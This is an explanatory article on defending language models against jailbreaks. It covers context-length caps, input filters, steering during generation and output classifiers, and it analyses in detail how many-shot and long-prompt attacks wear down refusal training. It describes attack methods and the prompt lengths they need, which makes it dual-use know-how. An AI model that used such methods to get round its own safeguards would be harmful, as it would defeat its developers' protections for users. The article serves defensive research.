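# Jailbreak defences: context-length limits, filtering before and during generation, and what happens to them as models grow

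## What a jailbreak is and where a defence can act

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a language model to give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models to refuse requests for things like malware and weapon designs. A jailbreak gets around that training through the wording or arrangement of the input alone. Some jailbreaks work for a single question. A universal jailbreak is one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, though studies set the threshold differently.

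Developers can respond by retraining the model or by putting safeguards around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A safeguard can be part of the system without changing the model. According to Anthropic's developer page *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the two products have the same capabilities, but Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's safety classifiers and is available only through a programme called Project Glasswing.

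Safeguards around a model work only while the provider runs the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that anyone who downloads them can switch off the surrounding checks.

### From prompt to answer

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token is about four characters or three-quarters of a word in English, so a 1,500-word essay is roughly 2,000 tokens. The count varies with the model and the language.

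From the whole sequence of tokens the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The system picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities from the longer sequence. The loop runs until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer, or until it reaches a length limit. Researchers call this step-by-step choice decoding. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁ … *y*ₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product of the single steps:

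P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each token the model chooses becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so an early choice can set the direction of the rest of the output.

The simplest decoding rule always takes the most probable token. Chat systems more often draw at random according to the probabilities, after some adjustment. The commonest adjustment is temperature, a number T by which the system divides the model's raw scores z before it turns them into probabilities:

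pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 99% and 1%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. Other settings restrict the draw to the few most probable tokens. Because the model draws each token at random, the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. Many current models also write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before the visible answer. They generate it token by token in the same way, and the user may never see it.

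The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, everything counts towards this limit, including the operator's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, documents, and the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that a typical window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words.

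A model can pick up a pattern from examples in its context window without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt lists twenty customer complaints, each followed by a department's name, the model will assign the twenty-first to a department, even though nobody trained it for that task. A new conversation starts without the pattern. The many-shot attack is a jailbreak that exploits this ability by filling a long prompt with examples of the unwanted behaviour.

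### What refusal training changes

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives and rarely refuses. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example answers, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the kinds of answer that people rate highly. Refusal training, the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, makes the tokens that open a refusal far more likely after such a request than the tokens that open an answer. The model still keeps most of what it learned in pre-training, including about subjects such as locks or pathogens.

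Safety training can change a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two chat models with their base models on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. At every token of the answer, it measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is how far one probability distribution departs from another. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, each chat model and its base model predicted much the same continuation.

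Qi and colleagues also took base models without any refusal training and fixed the opening words of each answer to a stock refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a fixed opening and to 2.1% with the most effective one. A few words of apology had most of the effect of safety training, because text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to comply.

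They trace this to the training process. People who write example answers do not write ones that start to comply and then break off. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening for which it could lose reward. The model therefore gets almost no practice at stopping halfway, so if an input makes a different opening likely, the rest of the answer can be close to what the base model would have written. The UK AI Security Institute found that the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extracted was nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

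Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, and newer training can reach further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged method that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did, and links this to better resistance when an attacker controls the opening of the answer. Developers want other properties too. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) applied three training methods to three open models and found none that delivered all the properties it tested for: refusal spread beyond a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits.

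To remove the capability itself, developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data or try to make a finished model "unlearn" it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current unlearning methods can be fragile and can damage other abilities. If a model still has the knowledge, its provider can add defences that do not depend on the model refusing.

### Four points where a defence can act

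Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to break into a house, and has arranged the request so that the model would probably answer. The provider has four chances to intervene before the user sees the answer.

A defence can start by limiting the length of the prompt. Every system already has some limit. Anthropic's interface, for example, returns an error if the prompt alone exceeds the context window, and the model generates nothing. For safety, a provider can set the limit lower than the model requires. This kind of limit takes almost no compute to enforce, but it ignores what the prompt contains, so it treats a long contract and a long jailbreak the same way.

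If the burglary request is short enough, the provider can check it with an input filter before the model generates anything. Some filters look for statistically unusual text, such as text with high perplexity, which means that a language model assigns it a low probability. Others are guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts as safe or harmful. A filter may block the prompt. A provider may also rewrite it or attach safety instructions, which *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) classes separately as input modification. Either way, the provider acts on the prompt alone, without knowing whether the model would have refused it.

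During generation, a defence can change how the system turns the model's probabilities into tokens. It might make the opening words of a refusal more likely. *DIESEL* (2024) steers the choice towards safer continuations and ends the answer if no safe one exists. This kind of defence leaves the weights unchanged but needs access to the probabilities at each step, which a business that rents a model through another company's interface often lacks.

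The last place a defence can act is on the text the model produces. An output classifier is a separate model that scores generated text for harm and can stop it. An exchange classifier judges the output together with the prompt that led to it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) includes an example of how this helps, in which a guard model passes a prompt as safe on its own but flags it when given the answer as well.

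An output check can wait for the finished answer or run while the model is still writing, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers can. *FreoStream* (2026) formalises the running check. At step *t*, the guard receives the prompt, the tokens so far and the newest token, and returns a verdict (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). It has to decide without seeing later tokens, so if the burglary answer opens with harmless remarks about door locks, the guard may let several sentences through before anything objectionable appears.

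A probe is a small classifier that reads, instead of text, the guarded model's internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token. The model produces activations both while it processes the prompt and while it writes, so a provider can use a probe at either stage.

Papers name these defences inconsistently. "Pre-generation filtering" sometimes means screening prompts and sometimes means stopping harmful text before the user sees it, which can happen only after the model has generated something. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) uses "post-hoc" both for filters that act before generation and for those that act after it. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines a "guardrail" as a layer that follows generation, whereas the classification in *HE-Guardrail* (2026) allows for guardrails that inspect the prompt, the model's internal signals or the response. The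 terms "input filter" and "output classifier" distinguish screening a prompt from checking an answer, two jobs that rely on different information and have different drawbacks.

Providers often combine these defences. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write a typical deployment as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt. The inner filter screens the prompt, the model answers, and the outer filter checks the answer. A jailbreak then has to get past both filters and still produce a harmful answer.

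### Four measures of a defence

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer. To measure it, researchers apply a jailbreak to each of a set of harmful requests, and a judge, commonly another language model, decides whether each output is harmful. A lower rate means a stronger defence, but the figure depends on what counts as an attempt. If a model refuses a certain prompt 99% of the time, the probability that it answers at least once in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attack success rate is therefore 1% if each try counts as an attempt, but about 63% if all 100 tries count as one.

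It also matters where in the system successful attacks are counted. Xin and colleagues object that earlier studies counted a success whenever the model alone gave a harmful answer, ignoring filters that would have caught it in a real product. For robots and other agents that act in an environment, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) separates the share of unsafe episodes in which the guard never intervenes from the share in which the harm occurs, because a robot can fail to carry out an instruction that gets past the guard. Similarly, for text, the UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance does not show whether its information was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

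A false positive is a legitimate request or answer that a defence blocks. For example, a novelist writing a burglary scene may ask much the same question as a burglar. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate test items that a defence blocks, and it depends heavily on which items the testers choose. Almost any filter would score well on a test set of recipes. Xin and colleagues therefore matched each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. Attack success and false positives should be judged together, since a filter could stop every attack by blocking everything. Many classifiers return a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which to block. A lower threshold catches more jailbreaks but also causes more false positives.

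Added computation is the processing a defence needs beyond what the guarded model uses. A guard model has to process harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so the added computation grows with the number and length of requests. An input filter can offset part of this, because the prompts it rejects never reach the larger model it guards.

Delay is the extra time a defence adds before the first words appear or before the answer is complete. A defence that uses more computing does not always add more delay. A classifier that runs alongside the model on separate hardware uses more computing but may add hardly any delay. A check on the finished answer, even one that needs little computing, makes the user wait until the model has stopped writing before reading anything. The number of requests in progress can also matter, and *Trust The Typical* (2026) times several guards, in milliseconds,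 on batches of 8 to 64 responses. If a guard checks each of a robot's actions before the robot carries it out, the delay can make the robot act less often.

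## Why refusals weaken as prompts grow longer

A model that refuses a harmful request in a short prompt may answer the same request at the end of a long one. In 2024 Anthropic measured this by testing the many-shot attack on five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Anthropic varied the number of examples of unwanted behaviour in the prompt and recorded how the models answered a new question that followed.

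Some of the questions asked for harmful help, such as with weapons or disinformation. Others were yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, and the rest were harmless questions that a jailbroken model would answer with an insult. Anthropic reports that overall, the attack on Claude 2.0 did not work at all with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. On requests for harmful help, the change was gradual. The table gives the share of requests in each category that Claude 2.0 answered harmfully.

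| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Even with 205 examples, the attack failed on most of the violent or hateful requests. It worked more consistently on the other two kinds of question. With 256 examples, Claude 2.0 gave insulting replies more than 90% of the time, and on the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models. In the harmful-help tests, the success rate was still rising at the longest prompt length, nearly 70,000 tokens.

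A separate group within the team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests to Claude 2.0. The best other jailbreak that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model succeeded on 2%.

### The power law and its parameters

Success rates are not very informative while a model still refuses almost everything. If the chance of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with a few hundred questions will record zero both times. Anthropic therefore also measured the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer. With natural logarithms, this value is 13.8 for a probability of one in a million, 4.6 for 1%, and 0.69 for 50%. A lower value means the attack is working better.

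Averaged over many questions, the value followed a simple formula:

E[−log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The number of examples is *n*. *C* sets the height of the curve, since the value with a single example is *C* + *K*. The exponent *α* sets how fast the value falls as examples accumulate, and Anthropic treats it as the speed of in-context learning. *K* is the floor that the value approaches as *n* grows. If *K* is zero, enough examples can bring the probability of the harmful answer as close to 100% as the attacker likes.

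Researchers call a relationship of this form a power law. Each doubling of *n* multiplies the first term by the same factor, 2^(−α), whether the prompt goes from 2 examples to 4 or from 128 to 256. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(value) = log C − α·log n

so on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes the results lie on a straight line with slope −α. If K is above zero, the line bends and levels off towards the floor.

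Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5, K is zero, and the harmful answer is a single word. With one example the value is 8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.03%. The value falls to 2 (14%) with 16 examples, 1 (37%) with 64, and 0.5 (61%) with 256.

A defence could raise this line or flatten it. Doubling C to 16 raises the whole line, so the attacker needs 256 examples instead of 64 to reach 37%. Halving α to 0.25, with C still at 8, makes the line less steep, and the attacker needs 4,096. If α is zero, the line is flat and extra examples don't help the attacker. The safety training that Anthropic examined mostly raised C, which doesn't stop the attack because a longer prompt can make up the difference. An attacker can also lower C again. When Anthropic combined the examples with a different kind of jailbreak, C fell and a shorter prompt was enough.

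### The link to ordinary learning from examples

The same type of curve appears in tasks unrelated to safety. Anthropic gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 varying numbers of examples from six standard test sets, including logic puzzles, trivia and common-sense questions. On all six, the negative log-probability of the right answer fell as a power law with the number of examples. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the attack works through in-context learning. If so, a developer who removes the weakness may also damage the model's ability to learn from the examples customers put in their prompts.

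Anthropic also worked out a toy model of how such a power law could arise. In this model, one part of the network condenses each example into a list of numbers, and a later part averages these lists and uses the average to choose an answer. With few examples, the average depends heavily on which ones are in the prompt. Its variance around the long-run value shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. To a first approximation, these deviations raise the probability of a harmful answer as often as they lower it, so they cancel out. A smaller, second-order effect remains and also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the expected probability of a harmful answer approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. Anthropic left it to later work to test whether large models contain this mechanism.

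### Larger models and the exponent

Anthropic ran the attack on Claude 2.0 models of several sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning, and fitted a power law to the results for each. The larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and had larger exponents. With C at 8 and K at zero, for instance, raising the exponent α from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the number of examples needed for a 37% probability from 64 to 16. A developer who trains a bigger model of the same kind and changes nothing else may therefore reduce the number of examples an attacker needs.

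On some tests, the exponent did not depend on model size. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anthropic tried a formula in which the exponent is the same at every size and only the floor changes. The formula fitted the results on two harmless tests, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), but it did not seem to fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

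Later work has added little on this point. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects published findings on how various risks change with model size. For jailbreaks, the only finding it lists of risk increasing with size is Anthropic's from 2024. Other jailbreak studies it lists found no relation to size, or found that larger models with safety training were harder to attack. Canale notes that most such comparisons involve two to five model sizes within one family, which is little data for fitting a trend.

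### Why a small remaining probability is enough

The year before the many-shot experiments, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that a model still has some probability of showing.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

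P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊

Here *w* (α in the original notation) is the weight of the bad source before the model has seen any prompt. Safety training makes *w* very small, but the proof assumes that it stays above zero. The proof also assumes that every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1, and that text from the bad source has an average score of at most some negative number *γ*, whatever the prompt. Finally, the two sources must be distinguishable, meaning that on text typical of the bad source, their predictions for the next sentence differ by an average KL divergence of more than *β*, however long the text already is.

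The rest is Bayes' rule. A reader who does not know which of two authors wrote a document becomes surer with every sentence, and a model that predicts text from a mixture behaves in the same way. Each sentence that is typical of the bad source raises the logarithm of the odds in its favour by at least β on average. The odds start at about *w*, so they are even after roughly log(1/w)/β sentences. Beyond that point the bad source dominates what the model writes next. In full, a prompt of

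(1/β)·(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the average behaviour score below γ + ε, where *ε* is as small a margin as one likes.

Because *w* enters only through its logarithm, even a large reduction in *w* adds few sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. For models in the Llama family and two behaviours, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log(1/w) lies between 18 and 30, which puts *w* between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Their estimates of β run from 5 to 20. With log(1/w) at 20 and β at 5, the odds are even after four sentences, and making *w* a thousand times smaller adds fewer than two sentences.

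The same reasoning covers some common precautions. If the operator puts a fixed instruction to behave well before the user's text, the length of the prompt needed to overcome it grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. If the system generates several answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the text it conditions on and pull it back towards good behaviour, so the user has to supply more text in total than a single prompt would require.

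The theorem applies to real models only as far as the mixture assumption holds. Nobody can separate a trained model into a good and a bad source, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to express disagreeable attitudes, sampled text from the copy, and fed that text to the ordinary chat model. The chat model became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to what their fitted values predicted. Claude 2.0's behaviour, by contrast, changed over hundreds of examples. But expressing a disagreeable attitude is much easier than giving accurate instructions for something dangerous, and an attacker seldom has text that fits the bad source so well.

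Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times smaller in the base model than in the chat model. They conjecture that training with human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct from good behaviour, so less text can bring it out.

### A Bayesian curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the same idea into a curve that researchers can fit to data. Their model learner starts with a prior probability for each task it might be facing, and updates these probabilities after each example. With two possibilities, the behaviour shown in the examples (h) and everything else (o), the probability of one more example of the same kind after *n* examples is

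[ρₕ·pₕ^(kn+1) + ρₒ·pₒ^(kn+1)] / [ρₕ·pₕ^(kn) + ρₒ·pₒ^(kn)]

The *ρ* values are the prior probabilities of the two possibilities, and the *p* values are the probabilities of such an example under each. The exponent *k* measures how much the learner learns from each example. The expression is a weighted average of pₕ and pₒ, and each example multiplies the odds in favour of h by (pₕ/pₒ)^k.

Suppose the prior probability of the harmful behaviour is 0.1%, pₕ is 0.9, pₒ is 0.3 and k is 1. Each example then triples the odds of the harmful behaviour. The learner gives that behaviour a weight of 42% after 6 examples and 98% after 10. If safety training lowers the prior tenfold, the attacker needs about two more examples to reach the same weight. If it lowers pₕ instead, the model becomes worse at the behaviour itself, and no number of examples will restore that ability.

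The curve's advantage over the power law is that each parameter has a meaning, so researchers can ask what safety training changes. Arora and colleagues fitted the curve to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. They found that post-training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but did not make the behaviour harder to learn from examples. In Anthropic's terms, this resembles shifting the line without changing its slope. In small models trained on artificial text, fine-tuning also changed the prior more slowly as model size increased, so larger models needed more fine-tuning to suppress an unwanted task.

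On those small models, Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian curve with three others, including Anthropic's power law. When fitted to all the data, the four had nearly equal average errors, between 2.7% and 2.8%. When fitted to only the first 5% of the points and used to predict the rest, the Bayesian curve had an error of 4.9% and the power law 6.2%, so the Bayesian curve is somewhat better for forecasting the effect of a longer prompt. Because all four curves fit the full data about equally well, a good fit is weak evidence that language models really perform Bayesian updating. The derivation also simplifies by treating all examples as identical and equally informative.

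### Long prompts without harmful examples

In most of Anthropic's tests, prompts with more examples were also longer, so the effect of the examples is hard to separate from the effect of length. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the two independently. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, using 50 clearly harmful requests that models had refused in a short prompt. They ran each test five times, with the examples in a different order each time, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

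Prompt length mattered more than the number of examples. The success rate followed a similar pattern whether 128, 512 or 2,048 examples filled the 128,000 tokens, and it rose sharply near the maximum length. Changing the topic of the examples made little difference.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the harmful examples with other material. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well, and better in the Llama models. In several models, ordinary prose and even meaningless filler text worked as well as the harmful examples or better.

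These results do not fit easily with the idea that the model learns to comply from harmful examples. Harmless questions and answers might still teach it something, since they show an assistant that answers whatever it is asked. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that the model develops a general tendency to respond. But meaningless prose contains no questions or answers from which to learn compliance. The success rate also peaked within the first thousand tokens or so, fell, and rose again towards the maximum length, whereas under Anthropic's power law more examples can only make a harmful answer more likely.

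An important limitation of the experiments is that the prompts in the main comparisons also told the model to play a malicious role. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, though they weakened somewhat near the maximum length. The results may therefore show a weakness to hostile instructions surrounded by a lot of other text, which is different from the weakness Anthropic measured.

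The content of the examples does matter in some models. Kim and colleagues found that harmful examples made the base version of Llama 3.1 8B more likely to give harmful answers, while harmless ones did not, as learning from examples would predict. The instruction-tuned version showed the reverse pattern. Llama 3.1's developers reported that they had trained it against the many-shot attack, which may be why harmful examples had much less effect. In Anthropic's tests on Claude 2.0, long prompts containing only examples from the discrimination category failed to bring out deceptive content.

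Long prompts probably weaken refusals in at least two ways. A model can learn a behaviour from examples in the prompt, which both the power law and the Bayesian curve describe. Refusal training may also work less reliably in very long prompts, whatever they contain. Kim and colleagues did not identify what causes this second effect. A defence that looks only for harmful examples would miss it.

### Measurements on newer models

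Nobody appears to have published a many-shot curve for a model released in 2026. Even recent work on the attack uses older models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), for instance, reports results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024. It is therefore unknown whether the exponents that Anthropic found in the Claude 2.0 family apply to current models, which have much longer context windows and different safety training.

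Two studies have tested more recent models on long prompts without filling them with harmful examples. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models plainly worded harmful requests placed inside longer texts, as a control for a different experiment. With no added text, every model responded safely to all 100 requests. The average rate of safe responses fell only to 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100% at both lengths, while Gemini 3 Flash dropped to 72% and then to 55%. Gemini 3 Pro, from the same developer, was still at 96% with 64,000 tokens, so a long context does not have to weaken refusals much.

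Longer prompts can make agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, refuse more or less often. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. GPT-5 refused most of the tasks at every length tested. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but to half its starting level according to the main text.

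However, a model's refusal rate can change without its safety changing. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused many of the additional refusals in very long prompts. Grok 4 Fast refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but it had become so unreliable that it failed even at harmless tasks, so an attacker would have gained little.

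## Limiting how much text the model accepts

A provider can cap the length of a prompt without knowing why long prompts weaken refusals. The cap limits how many examples an attacker can include, as well as how much of the harmless or meaningless text that worked in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic describes a shorter context window as the simplest way to prevent the many-shot attack entirely. How short the window has to be depends on the model and on what else the attacker can do.

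### How tight the cap has to be

Under the power law that Anthropic fitted, with the floor K at zero, the attack reaches a target value t when C·n^(−α) = t. Solving for the number of examples gives

n = (C/t)^(1/α)

A cap that leaves room for fewer than n examples keeps the average value above t. Suppose the provider wants to keep the value above 1, which corresponds to a 37% chance of the harmful answer. With the earlier invented values, C = 8 and α = 0.5, the attacker needs (8/1)² = 64 examples to bring the value down to 1.

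To convert examples to tokens, the provider must assume a length for each example. The longest prompts in Anthropic's tests on harmful requests had 205 examples and nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens per example. The table applies that length to several invented cases, all with t = 1.

| Invented case | C | α | Examples needed | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 8 | 0.5 | 64 | 22,000 |
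| Larger model | 8 | 0.75 | 16 | 5,400 |
| Today's model, with a second attack technique | 4 | 0.5 | 16 | 5,400 |
| Larger model, with a second attack technique | 4 | 0.75 | 6 | 2,200 |
| Today's model after more safety training | 16 | 0.5 | 256 | 87,000 |

A cap of 20,000 tokens would be just tight enough for today's model. If the provider switches to the larger model and keeps the cap, an attacker can reach the same 37% with about a quarter of the permitted length. The cap can also become too loose for the same model if someone finds another technique that halves C. The provider therefore has to refit the curve for each new model and technique, and leave a margin for unpublished techniques.

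A 37% chance is also a lax standard. To keep the chance below 1% (a value of 4.6), the provider of today's model could allow only about three examples, or roughly 1,000 tokens. If more safety training raised C to 16, the limit would rise to about 12 examples, or 4,000 tokens. Training and a cap complement each other, because the cap stops the attacker from offsetting the higher C with a longer prompt. Anthropic suggests that a higher C might be enough for deployed models with a limited context, but doubts that this will last, because combining the attack with other jailbreaks lowers C again.

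Against Claude 2.0, the attack hardly worked with 8 examples and still failed on most requests with 32. The 4,000-token window typical in early 2023 has room for about 12 examples of average length, so with a cap of that size, this form of the attack would have had little effect.

A context limit protects less when the attack's examples are short. On the yes-or-no personality questions, the attack worked even on Llama 2 70B, which accepts at most 4,096 tokens. A provider that sets a limit in tokens has to consider the shortest examples that would work, and their length depends on the behaviour an attacker wants.

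### Short jailbreaks

Many jailbreaks are no longer than an ordinary question, so any usable cap would let them through. Anthropic tested one that adds a short string of characters, found by an optimisation procedure, to the request. When the prompt contained no examples, the string greatly increased the probability of a harmful answer. It had much less effect in longer prompts, so a cap would still allow the short prompts in which it works best.

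Kim and colleagues' experiments also support this, since the success rate had an early peak within about the first thousand tokens. A provider that caps prompts at 4,000 tokens still needs another defence against shorter prompts, and the cap adds little if that defence also works on long ones.

### What long input is worth to legitimate users

The leading models of late 2026 accept about a million tokens, some 250 times as many as a typical model did in early 2023. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, as does Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100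 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). A prompt to GPT-6.2 Astra can hold about 2,700 examples of 340 tokens each, roughly ten times the largest number in Anthropic's experiments.

Customers use large context windows for long documents and software. A million tokens can hold a 1,500-page book, according to AI Toolbox, or 50,000 lines of code, according to Google Cloud's *Long context*. At the same rates, a cap of 20,000 tokens would hold 30 pages or 1,000 lines. A lawyer could not submit a long contract in one piece, and a programmer could show the model only a few files at a time.

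Some projects exceed even the largest window. *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes how Gemini 4 Argon helped Google's Chrome team restructure tens of millions of lines of code in weeks instead of months. At 20 tokens a line, ten million lines come to 200 million tokens, about 200 times the model's window, so the model must have worked on one part at a time. A lower cap would not rule out such a project, but the model would have less of the surrounding code available at each step.

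Agents use up the window as they work. In Pi, a coding agent, every file the agent reads and every command it runs adds to the history sent with each request, until the total exceeds the window (Earendil, *How Compaction Works in Pi*, 2026). Under a cap of 20,000 tokens, an agent could reach that point after opening a handful of files. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks, which is more than its window holds at once, and that it uses its own notes to improve its work.

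Researchers have measured the benefit most precisely for learning from examples. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, gave models up to a few thousand labelled examples and asked them to classify new items, such as questions from bank customers. For a version of Llama 2 7B that accepts 80,000 tokens, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five tasks, and by 50.8 points on one of them.

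They also tested the original Llama 2 7B, whose window is about 4,000 tokens. Comparing the two versions shows roughly how much accuracy is lost under a cap, though the long-window version also had extra training. The table gives the best accuracy for each setting. Its last column shows a partial remedy, in which a search program picks the stored examples most similar to each new item, so the prompt can be short.

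| Task | Categories | 4,000 tokens, random examples | 80,000 tokens, random examples | 4,000 tokens, retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (questions) | 6 | 82% | 90% | 91% |
| TREC-fine (questions) | 50 | 61% | 77% | 79% |
| NLU (commands to an assistant) | 68 | 77% | 88% | 90% |
| Banking-77 (bank queries) | 77 | 56% | 88% | 93% |
| Clinic-150 (mixed requests) | 151 | 61% | 89% | 88% |

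With random examples, the small window scored 8 to 32 points lower than the large one. With retrieved examples, it matched or beat the large window on four of the five tasks and was within two points on the fifth. For this kind of work, a business could accept a cap with little loss in performance if it is willing to build the search program.

Fine-tuning is another substitute. Bertsch and colleagues found that it generally needed more data than learning from the prompt, but that full fine-tuning on far more examples than fit in the window gave the best results on most tasks. Customers can't always fine-tune a model. According to TrustList, OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-6.2 Astra.

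Extra examples help some tasks and models more than others. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, found gains in classification and summarisation but no clear trend in translation and reasoning. When Bertsch and colleagues tried two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on the Clinic-150 task, accuracy levelled off early. Both studies date from 2024, and current models may need even fewer examples. Today, a cap on input length probably does more harm by restricting work with documents, code and agents than by limiting the number of examples.

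Where many examples do help, no single length limit separates useful prompts from dangerous ones. The examples in Bertsch and colleagues' classification tasks average 21 to 27 tokens, depending on the task, so a thousand take 21,000 to 27,000 tokens. About 60 to 80 of the longer examples in Anthropic's attack fit in the same space, which is enough to get harmful answers from Claude 2.0 in a substantial share of cases.

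### Partial caps

A provider can restrict the long window only for certain users, products or subjects. Limits by user already exist for commercial reasons. According to AI Toolbox, the Gemini app gives people without a paid plan 32,000 tokens, Plus subscribers 128,000, and Pro and Ultra subscribers one million. An attacker can buy a subscription, and even the free allowance has room for more than 90 examples of 340 tokens, enough for the attack to have worked fairly often on Claude 2.0. For safety, a provider would have to tie the long window to something harder to get, such as a verified identity, and would still be exposed to stolen accounts and dishonest customers.

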